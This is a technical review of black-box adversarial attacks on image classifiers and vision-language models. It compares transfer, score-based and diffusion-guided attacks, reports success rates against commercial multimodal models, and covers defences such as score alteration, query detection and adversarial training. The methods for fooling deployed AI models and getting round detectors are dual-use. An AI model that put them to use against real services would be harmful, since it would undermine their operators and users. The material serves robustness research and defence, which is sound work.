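In tests by Wang and colleagues, the newer attacks AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also averages gradients from nearby points. Their average success rates over all 13 targets were 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues also found that some papers had compared input-varying attacks only with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker.

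TA-Bench had exposed similar problems three years earlier. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested more than 30 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Ten networks served as both surrogates and targets, and all ten classified every chosen image correctly before the attack, so any later error was due to the attack.

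Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of momentum and input changes. The best one reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%, a success rate of about 58%. Replacing its type of momentum with either of two others changed the result by at most 0.04 percentage points, although each had been presented as a separate advance. Mixing in other images, which improves some attacks when used alone, weakened this one and raised the targets' accuracy to 44.11%.

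They also showed that tests can overstate transfer by skipping a target's normal preprocessing. Many classifiers resize and crop an image before reading it. Restoring these steps raised average accuracy on I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 from 86.16% to 87.79%, so attack success fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Examples stored only as decimal numbers cause a related problem, and Wang and colleagues advise saving them as ordinary image files before testing, since that is how an attacker would submit them.

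### Comparing attackers with different access

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and argues that researchers should compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge and access. It classifies attackers by whether they can query the target, how much of its output they see, how much data they have, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. It also records whether the attacker has ready-made surrogates.

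One experiment shows how much access to surrogates matters. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses surrogates, had beaten the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates and tried transferred examples first, much as in the hybrid attack of 2019.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
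| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal access, the ranking reversed, and the Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. The original result reflected the value of having surrogates more than the quality of the attack. BlackboxBench's score-based rankings call for the same caution because MCG and P-RGF had surrogates and the Square Attack did not.

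Attacks can appear to do worse when they use more of the model's output. In a test of targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack for a model that returns only its top class and that class's score. A decision-based attack that ignored the score mostly did better than this adapted attack. This result shows only that attacks for this setting are still poor.

Researchers usually give transfer attacks the same number of steps, but some attacks take much longer per step. Suya and colleagues compared two targeted attacks on DenseNet-201. MIDI-FGSM, which uses momentum and random resizing, succeeded slightly less often than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and succeeded more often when both ran for the same time. Given enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

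An attacker can't tell from the surrogate how many steps to run. In the same tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the surrogates' loss kept rising.

### A matched comparison

BlackboxBench's results for score-based and transfer attacks differ in too many ways to compare directly. The Square Attack's 100% success rate on ResNet-50 and a transfer attack's 78.5% average across 17 networks are weak evidence of how the two would do against the same target. Three of the 17 networks are designed to resist attacks, which lowers the transfer average, while the 17 also include surrogates, which raise it.

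The difference in images may matter less. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 validation images and found that average results and rankings barely changed, although results for individual images varied widely. But they did not include the competition images in this check. Another difference is that the score-based success rate excludes images that the target misclassified before the attack, while the transfer rate appears to count them as successes.

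A matched test would run score-based and transfer attacks on the same target networks, none of them used as surrogates, and on the same images, all classified correctly by the targets. For each image, targeted attacks of both kinds would aim for the same class. Every target would apply its normal preprocessing, and image size would be fixed, because every kind of attack in BlackboxBench succeeded less often on smaller images. The results would be curves of success rate against perturbation budget, with a white-box attack and random noise for comparison.

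The score-based attacker could be given the transfer attacker's surrogates to test what queries add to them, or denied them to test whether scores can replace a surrogate. The transfer attacker should get two trials, one with a single submission per image and one with as many as the score-based attacker makes. In the second trial, the transfer attacker would see only the target's label, so the remaining gap between the two attackers would measure the value of the scores. Both attackers would have the same computing time.

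Bhagoji and colleagues' 2018 experiments met several of these conditions, with the same targets and budgets for both kinds of attack. But they used small images, allowed the transfer attacker one submission, and came before most of the techniques that made transfer attacks much stronger.

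## Score queries inside a diffusion model, 2026

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, compared score-based and transfer attacks on the same images and the same eleven target models. They are not the group that developed ZOO. Most of the attacks they tested had no norm limit and only had to keep the image looking natural. With 720 queries per image, their score-based attack beat every transfer attack's average result on both success and image quality. However, they tested transfer from only one surrogate at a time, which weakens the claim about success more than the claim about quality.

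### Attacks without a norm limit

An unrestricted attack has no norm limit, so it can change many pixel values by a large amount. It might repaint a wall in a photograph, which someone who has never seen the original may not notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting image by three conditions: people still give it its original label, the target gives it a different one, and people rate it about as unmodified as real images. Attackers have two reasons to drop the norm limit. Adversarial training works best against changes within the norm it was designed for, and *IDATA* (2026) argues that changes to an image's content transfer better than pixel noise, but that pixel limits prevent them.

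Early transfer results were moderate. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), images generated to fool one MNIST network fooled others at most 37.0% of the time.

Without a norm, researchers need another measure of distortion. Most use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for judging image generators. It compares two sets of images. Inception-v3 turns each image into 2,048 features, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features in the two sets:

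FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

With a single feature, the FID (lower is better) reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If one set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

A single image has no meaningful FID, as *Detecting GAN generated errors* (2019) points out, so a few ruined pictures among 1,000 can go unnoticed. FID also ignores which altered image came from which original. The attack in *NatADiff* (2025) creates a new picture of the same class, yet its FID of 66.1 is close to the 65.4 of DiffAttack, which edits the original. Lee and Kim's *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) discusses changes to an image generator that improve individual pictures but raise the FID. In one case, a drift towards simpler compositions caused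 two thirds of the increase.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that FID is biased for any finite set of images, and that the bias differs between generators even when the sets are the same size. The 1,000 unaltered images in the 2026 test score 57.8 against ImageNet's validation set, so only the excess over 57.8 can reflect an attack's effect. Since one attack scored 57.6, differences of a few tenths mean little.

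Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six unrestricted attacks, including the diffusion attacks DiffAttack and ACA. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), real images averaged between 0.6 and 1.0 and altered ones between −1.7 and −0.5, so people could tell them apart for every attack. A Fréchet distance based on another network's features ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from people's ratings. Set size probably explains part of this, because smaller sets tend to have larger distances, and the attack with the best distance supplied about 2,700 images while the one with the worst supplied about 240.

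### Steering the reconstruction

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Stable Diffusion, the model in the 2026 attack, works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the latent has 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker encodes the image and runs the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards, which adds noise that the model can later remove.
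2. The attacker runs a score-based attack on the noisy latent, changing each number by at most 0.1. For each query, the attacker decodes the latent into a picture and submits it, looking for changes that raise the log probability of the strongest wrong class.
3. The model removes some of the noise, and the attacker runs the score-based attack again. This happens five times.
4. The attacker decodes the final latent.

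Each of the six rounds uses up to 60 or 120 queries, so an image takes at most 360 or 720. A round ends early if the target misclassifies the picture.

Chen and colleagues tried six score-based attacks in this role: NES, Bandits, SignHunter, SimBA, the Square Attack and ZOsignSGD. ZOsignSGD works like NES but uses forward differences, with 30 directions for each estimate. By the q/d result, the estimate's alignment with the gradient is about 0.10 in the latent space and 0.014 in pixel space, which helps explain why a few hundred queries are enough.

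The absence of a pixel limit also helps. The ZOsignSGD version's average pixel error corresponds to a root mean square change of about 17 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or an L2 distance of about 27. The earlier score-based attacks on Inception-v3 had to stay within an L2 distance of 5. Much of the change probably comes from encoding and rebuilding the picture, because the SimBA version still changes it by about 15 levels, though it fools the targets far less often.

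Denoising keeps the picture natural, but it also pulls the latent back towards the original class. Two optional forms of guidance counter this pull:

- Adaptive-target guidance uses one extra query per denoising step to find the target's current runner-up class, and then has the diffusion model steer towards that class as well as the original.
- Target-search guidance uses up to 61 extra queries per step to look for a slightly altered version of the text prompt that makes the target less certain of the original class.

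Neither is strong alone. ResNet-50 classified 85.2% of images correctly under the first and 67.9% under the second when the attacker left the latent unchanged, compared with 20.8% when the attacker changed the latent without guidance.

### Results on eleven targets

The images were the 1,000 from the 2017 attack competition. The targets were five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The results give the targets' accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The strongest transfer attack was APA-GC, from *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). APA-GC first tunes a diffusion model to reproduce the image closely, then changes the latent to fool a surrogate. APA-SG is a version with approximate gradients.

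| Attack | Queries per image | Average accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack, transfer | none | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA, transfer | none | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-SG, transfer | none | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC, transfer | none | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD, no guidance | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD, no guidance | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| ZOsignSGD, adaptive-target, weak | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 |
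| ZOsignSGD, adaptive-target, strong | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
| ZOsignSGD, target-search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |

With 360 queries and no guidance, the best score-based attack had a lower success rate than APA-GC. With 720 queries, its success rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than APA-GC's, well beyond the variation between random seeds, and its FID was only 1.8 above that of the unaltered images, compared with 14.2 for APA-GC. If accuracy fell steadily between the two budgets, the score-based attack would match APA-GC's success rate at about 500 queries.

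Adaptive-target guidance put the score-based attack ahead with only 365 queries but worsened FID somewhat. Target-search guidance hardly changed FID, but for ZOsignSGD the extra queries helped more when the attacker used them on the latent.

At 720 queries, the unguided attack beat APA-GC on ten of the eleven targets and lost narrowly on the transformer Swin-B. Its largest leads were on the two Mixers, where it cut accuracy to about 4.5%, compared with 17.4% and 19.5% for APA-GC. Without the Mixers, its average lead falls to 3.6 points.

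The choice of score-based method mattered even more. At 720 queries, NES, SignHunter and Bandits also beat APA-GC, but accuracy was still 24.1% under the Square Attack and 70.8% under SimBA. SimBA changes one latent number at a time, so in a round of 120 queries it can try only about 80 of the 3,136, while ZOsignSGD changes all of them at every step. The Square Attack had been the best of these methods on pixels under L-infinity, so the ranking on pixels does not hold for latents.

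### Adversarially trained targets

Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks, whose average accuracy on unaltered images was 83.2%. APA-GC reduced it to 16.5%. Unguided ZOsignSGD reduced it to 15.5% with 360 queries and 9.6% with 720, at an FID of 59.2, so here it slightly outperformed APA-GC even with the smaller budget. Strong adaptive-target guidance reduced accuracy to 5.5%.

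These networks are weak tests of a defence. Three of them went through ensemble adversarial training, which stopped most transfer attacks but not gradient estimation in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments. Under the 720-query attack, the three adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 kept 7.0% to 10.1% accuracy, only slightly more than the ordinary version's 5.3%.

Newer defences can resist unrestricted attacks better. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, APA-GC with a ViT-B surrogate made an adversarially trained ViT-B from 2023 misclassify 42.1% of images, compared with more than 70% for the other defences. The 2026 comparison did not include a target of this kind.

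### One surrogate at a time

For each target, Chen and colleagues averaged the transfer results over all the other models that served as surrogates. This average describes an attacker who picks a surrogate at random, but a real attacker would avoid the poor ones. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, used the same images and targets. In that paper, DiffAttack reduced accuracy on the other models to 65.4% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and to 22.2% with ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt figure is close to the accuracy that remained after the unguided score-based attack with 360 queries, although DiffAttack's average in the 2026 table is 39.4%.

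APA-GC's results also depend on the surrogate. Jiang and colleagues report that it fooled other models on 88.0% of images from ResNet-50 and 74.8% from ViT-B. Four of their targets also appear in the 2026 test:

| Target | APA-GC from ResNet-50 | APA-GC, average surrogate | ZOsignSGD, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 2.4% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.5% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B | 24.4% | 21.0% | 13.1% |
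| Swin-B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The first column of results comes from a separate experiment, so small differences are not meaningful. Still, APA-GC with ResNet-50 as the surrogate clearly beat the score-based attack with 720 queries on MobileNet-v2 and came close to it on Inception-v3. Both targets are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50. APA-GC did much worse on the two transformers. The score-based attack does not depend on the target having a similar architecture to a surrogate.

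An attacker with nine surrogates could craft one example on each and submit all nine, which would succeed at least as often as the best single surrogate for that target. They could also attack several surrogates at once, which greatly improved transfer in other tests. Chen and colleagues tried neither, so a transfer attacker with a handful of queries might match or beat their unguided attack. The experiment shows that 720 score queries beat an average surrogate, but not that they beat the best transfer attack.

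The score-based attacker also saw the probability of every class. Chen and colleagues ran a decision-based attack on the same latents, which left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for ZOsignSGD and 12.8% for APA-GC. The decision-based attack did worse with more queries because it then moved its examples closer to the original image, and many returned to the correct class when saved as 8-bit files. Although this is only one decision-based method, the result suggests that the score-based attacks' lead over transfer attacks depends on the scores.

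The score-based attack's advantage in image quality is better supported. A better surrogate would not necessarily remove it, since DiffAttack's FID with ConvNeXt was 73.3, worse than with any of the other five surrogates in the main 2023 comparison. The score-based attack also does better on measures that compare each altered image with its original. On LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look, unguided ZOsignSGD scored 0.107 at 720 queries, compared with 0.143 for DiffAttack and 0.220 for APA-GC (lower is better).

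Part of this advantage arises because the score-based attack stops changing the latent in each round once the target gives a wrong answer, while APA-GC runs for a fixed number of iterations. Transfer attacks can also trade success for quality. When Jiang and colleagues changed the text prompt instead of the latent, LPIPS fell from 0.23 to 0.09 and success from 88.0% to 62.1%. Testing each transfer attack at a single setting therefore gives little evidence of how well it could do at the score-based attack's level of quality.

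The 2026 comparison included no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an image with its original, and even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with what people saw.

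## Services that hide, alter or monitor their scores

Score-based attacks need accurate scores and usually many queries, so a service can weaken these attacks by hiding or altering its scores or by monitoring for suspicious queries. These measures don't stop an attacker who crafts an example offline and submits it once. On vision-language models, which answer in text, transfer attacks now mostly do better than query-only attacks. Adversarial training reduces the success of both score-based and transfer attacks, though an attacker with adversarially trained surrogates can recover some of that success.

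### Labels and partial scores

Since an untargeted attacker needs only the two highest scores, an ImageNet classifier gains no protection from such attacks by hiding the other 998.

Hiding the runner-up's score makes small changes harder to detect. Suppose a small change to the bagel photograph doubles the probability of "guillotine" from 1.15% to 2.3%. The log-score margin falls by 0.7, which is easy to see, but the probability of "bagel" falls only from 97% to about 96%. A service that rounds its scores may not show that change at all.

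Hiding scores hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because the response may omit the target class. Ilyas and colleagues had to work around this problem when attacking Google Cloud Vision.

A bare label reveals even less. One way to get a rough score from labels is to add random noise to the image many times and count how often the label stays the same. If the true share is about one half, the standard error after n noisy copies is

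0.5 / √n

so measuring the share to within 0.01 takes about 2,500 queries. A service that returns scores gives comparable information in one. Far from the decision boundary, every copy gets the same label and the count reveals nothing. This helps explain why the targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 50 times as many queries when it lost the top class's score.

Attacks can also produce more distortion under these conditions. If the Boundary Attack or a similar method runs out of queries early, its image still fools the target, but the change may be large and obvious. If the change exceeds a fixed perturbation budget, the attack counts as a failure.

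Djilani and colleagues tested score-based and label-only attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On seven of these networks, the Square Attack, which uses scores, succeeded about four to seven times as often as SignFlip, which uses only labels. The two attacks also search differently, so access to scores may not explain the whole gap.

### Models that answer in text

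A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in ordinary language. It has no fixed list of classes, and many commercial services return only the text. An attacker using queries must find something in the reply to use in place of a score.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the similarity between the model's answer and a target sentence. A text encoder g turns each into a list of numbers, and the stand-in score for an image x is

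s(x) = g(answer to x) · g(target sentence)

The attacker then estimates the gradient of s with the random gradient-free method, starting from a transferred example. On open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the queries made the answers more like the target sentence than transfer alone did.

Similarity between answers is a coarse signal, however. A small change to the image often leaves the answer the same, so the slope is zero. When the wording does differ, the similarity shifts abruptly, even if the model's interpretation of the image has barely changed.

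Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, got a better signal by asking a model to compare two images than by asking it to rate its confidence about one. They first asked an open model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that an image contained a dog. The replies were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to show small improvements. When they asked which of two images was less likely to contain a dog, the replies agreed well enough with the model's internal scores to guide an attack.

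The Square Attack only needs to compare the image with and without each new square, because it only has to decide whether to keep the square. Rejecting a useful square wastes a query, while accepting a harmful one undoes some of the attack's progress. The attack accepted harmful squares mainly when the two images were almost equally good.

Zhang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 57 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 32/255 and up to 1,000 queries. An attack succeeded if the model answered that the original object was not in the image. The surrogates for the transfer attack were three versions of CLIP, an open model trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

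| Target | Queries alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
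| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer alone beat queries alone on nine of the ten models, with an average success rate of 61% against 30%, reversing the 2017 result. Unlike the 2017 attacker, who had every score but a poor surrogate, this attacker had good surrogates and no real scores.

Adding queries to the transfer attack raised the average success rate to 71%, with Claude Opus 4 accounting for a third of the total gain. Part of the improvement may come from repeated attempts, since the combined attack could try hundreds of images and the transfer attack only one. Submitting the same number of random variations while ignoring the replies would show how much comparing the replies adds.

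Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare images more reliably. The Qwen results support this, and the smallest Qwen model chose the first image every time. But the two Llama results differ by only one photograph, and the small Haiku was the easiest Claude model to fool. Targeted attacks guided by comparisons failed on Qwen and Llama but raised success on GPT-5 mini from 70.1% to 79.0%.

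### Transferred images against closed commercial models

Targeted transfer also works on current commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 11 of them, crafted without any queries. The attack, IAU-FOA, changes a source picture so that five open image encoders represent it much as they represent a chosen target picture. It matches both the overall representation and small groups of image patches, and it varies brightness and colour so that the change does not depend on one encoder's quirks.

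The L-infinity budget was 16/255. Each commercial model described the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words each, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table shows success rates on 1,000 image pairs for IAU-FOA and two earlier attacks with the same budget and surrogates.

| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
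|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
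| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

IAU-FOA averaged 71% across the 11 models. The criterion is looser than producing one exact class out of 1,000, so this rate is not comparable with targeted success rates on ImageNet classifiers. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar rating, in which the judge looks for the same main subject and ignores minor details. Still, the judge rarely passed unrelated pictures. COA, an older attack, averaged only 0.1% under the same criterion.

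An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its method fooled the model in 67% of tests on Claude 3.5 but produced the intended content in only 26%. The figures for M-Attack were 52% and 7%.

An attack that succeeds on one generation of models may succeed less often on the next. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, reports over 90% success on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its full title. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, M-Attack averaged 34.8% on six commercial models from 2026. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) likewise found small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. Newer attacks have recovered much of the lost success, though all three attacks in the table did worse on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5.

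The choice of surrogate still matters, as it does for classifiers. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), one set of images crafted on a version of CLIP was tested on matching pictures to captions. The images fooled another version of CLIP 83.5% of the time but ALBEF, a different kind of image-text model, only 32.0%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) says that attacks are harder to transfer to commercial models because the gap between surrogate and target is larger, and it uses several surrogates and varied inputs to compensate.

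Zhang and colleagues found transfer to Claude models much harder than to GPT models, and suggested that OpenAI's image encoder resembles CLIP. Jia and colleagues tested newer models with a wider set of surrogates and found the GPT models hardest to transfer to. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence about which company's models resist transfer in general.

Filtering the image before it reached the model helped only partly. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time without a filter, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after DISCO, a learned filter for removing adversarial changes. The smaller set was evidently easier, because all three attacks in the table had success rates about ten percentage points higher on it than on the full set for the same six models.

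### Altering scores but keeping the label

A service can keep returning scores and still mislead an attacker by changing the gap between the top two scores after the model makes its prediction. This leaves the label and the accuracy unchanged.

An early method of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), dates from 2022. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the scale within each. A true margin L becomes

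2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 6, a true margin of 4.4 appears as 1.6 and a better attack image with a margin of 4.0 appears as 2.0. An attacker who tries to lower the displayed margin therefore makes the image safer. The weakness is that an attacker who knows about the defence can try to raise the displayed margin instead. A later version replaces the straight lines with a wave, but each stretch of the wave still has a consistent direction.

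Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, address this by making the displayed margin jump between two lines. Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains L, and let r = L − b. The displayed margin is one of

upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower line: b + hτ − hr

with h = 0.3 and τ = 6 in the main tests. Narrow bands of L alternate between the two lines. On the upper line, a better attack image gets a lower displayed margin. On the lower line, it gets a higher one. Near the bagel photograph's margin of 4.4, the bands are 0.12 wide:

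| True margin | Line | Displayed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.40 | Upper | 4.88 |
| 4.30 | Lower | 0.51 |
| 4.25 | Lower | 0.53 |
| 4.10 | Upper | 4.67 |
| 1.00 | Upper | 2.50 |
| 0.20 | Lower | 1.74 |

An attacker who reaches a true margin of 4.30 sees a reported margin of 0.51 and believes the attack has nearly succeeded. Until the label changes, any further reduction in the true margin gives a reported margin higher than 0.51, so an attack that accepts only lower reported margins gets stuck. It can escape only if a single step takes the true margin from 4.30 to below zero. Reversing the direction doesn't help, because the attacker then gets stuck on the upper line.

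Fu and colleagues prove that, if each step changes the margin by less than e and the original margin is at least τ, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋

where p is the chance of landing on the upper line. The proof covers a version that chooses the line at random. With p = 0.5 and steps of at most 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048. Success rates in the experiments were much higher, probably because many photographs start with smaller margins and the Square Attack sometimes takes large steps.

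Fu and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. They used the ordinary Square Attack and three variants designed to cope with altered scores. In the table, the first figure is the network's accuracy under the ordinary attack and the second is its lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks. RND, another earlier defence, adds random noise to the input.

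| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% / 1.6% | 3.1% / 3.1% | 15.1% / 15.1% |
| RND, stronger noise | 53.3% / 53.1% | 53.8% / 53.8% | 73.0% / 73.0% |
| AAA, straight lines | 73.4% / 22.2% | 79.9% / 17.5% | 91.9% / 40.6% |
| AAA, wave | 52.4% / 36.8% | 61.7% / 41.5% | 70.5% / 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% / 60.9% | 76.4% / 66.3% | 91.0% / 81.4% |

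The Dashed Line Defense cut the ordinary attack's success rate on WideResNet-50 from 98.4% to 27.7%, and the most successful of four attack variants reached only 39.1%. It left accuracy on unaltered images at 100%, while RND's noise lowered it to between 95.7% and 97.5%. The variants' results may still overstate the protection, because the defence's designers chose the variants and all four build on the same attack.

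The defence disadvantages honest users who rely on the scores. Fu and colleagues show that the displayed margin differs from the true one by at most τ, but they do not measure calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. With τ = 6, the ratio between the top two probabilities can change by a factor of up to 403. In the bagel example, a true margin of 4.40 gives a displayed probability of about 98% for "bagel", and a true margin of 4.30 gives about 39%. Two almost identical photographs could therefore get very different scores, which is a serious problem for a user who sends low-confidence predictions to a person for checking. Djilani and colleagues describe AAA as improving calibration, so it avoids some of this problem.

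Altering scores does not affect label-only or transfer attacks, because the decision boundary stays the same. Good transfer attacks already fool most undefended networks on most images, so transfer is probably the better attack against a service that only alters its scores.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

Most score-based attacks submit many versions of one picture. At an L-infinity budget of 0.05, two versions can differ by at most 0.1 at any pixel value, while unrelated photographs usually differ by much more in many places. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed using this pattern to detect attacks. The service keeps a compact record of each user's earlier images, compares every new image with the most similar ones, and flags the user if too many are too close. This is called stateful detection because the decision depends on the user's history as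 well as the current image.

An attacker who crafts an example entirely on a surrogate sends the service only the finished image, so the service has no record of the intermediate versions. Transfer attacks that query the target, either to train a substitute on its outputs or to try several candidates for the same picture, do leave some trace. How noticeable it is depends on how many images the attacker submits and how similar they are.

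A detector's value depends heavily on its false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 users are attackers, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the others. It then flags about 110 users, about 100 of them innocent. Innocent users also submit similar images, such as successive video frames, a burst of photographs or several edits of one picture. Users of vision-language models often ask several questions about the same image.

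Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against their comparison attack with this kind of detection and by training models to refuse such comparisons, but warn that both could interfere with legitimate use. Fu and colleagues cite two newer detectors from 2025 and point out that detection limits the number of queries an attacker can make. Neither group measured how often detectors catch attacks or flag innocent users, so their results don't show whether detection is reliable enough for a large service.

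A service could also combine detection with altered scores. Under the Dashed Line Defense, the best attack variant still succeeded on 18.6% to 39.1% of images within 2,500 queries, and a detector that stopped the attacker earlier would lower those rates. Detection would help less against attacks that succeed within very few queries, such as the Square Attack on an undefended VGG-16.

### Training the model to resist attacks

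Adversarial training changes the decision boundary, so it can work regardless of which outputs the attacker sees. Bhagoji and colleagues found that some early versions stopped most transfer attacks but not score-based ones.

Djilani and colleagues tested newer defences with 5,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates for AutoAttack (the strongest white-box test), the best of ten pure transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates, and the Square Attack. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training, and the other four networks also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

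| Target | White-box | Best transfer | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% |

The score-based Square Attack succeeded at least five times as often as the best transfer attack on every network, and adversarial training did not remove this advantage. But it succeeded much less often than the white-box attack, so many images had adversarial examples that it failed to find.

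The choice of surrogate explains much of the transfer attacks' low success. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates, the transfer attack GHOST's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, close to the Square Attack's 8.7%. BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above the Square Attack's rate. However, BASES also makes some queries, and its new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller version of the target with the same defence. An attacker without a surrogate so similar to the target would probably do worse.

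The same surrogates lowered success against an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks, and the success rate of BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%. A transfer attacker therefore needs to know or guess how the target was defended. Publishing a strong defended model also gives attackers a better surrogate for similar models.

Combining a defended network with an ordinary one can make it more vulnerable to transfer attacks. One such combination was the second most robust of the tested models against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than networks with simple adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this is because the ordinary network resembles the surrogates.

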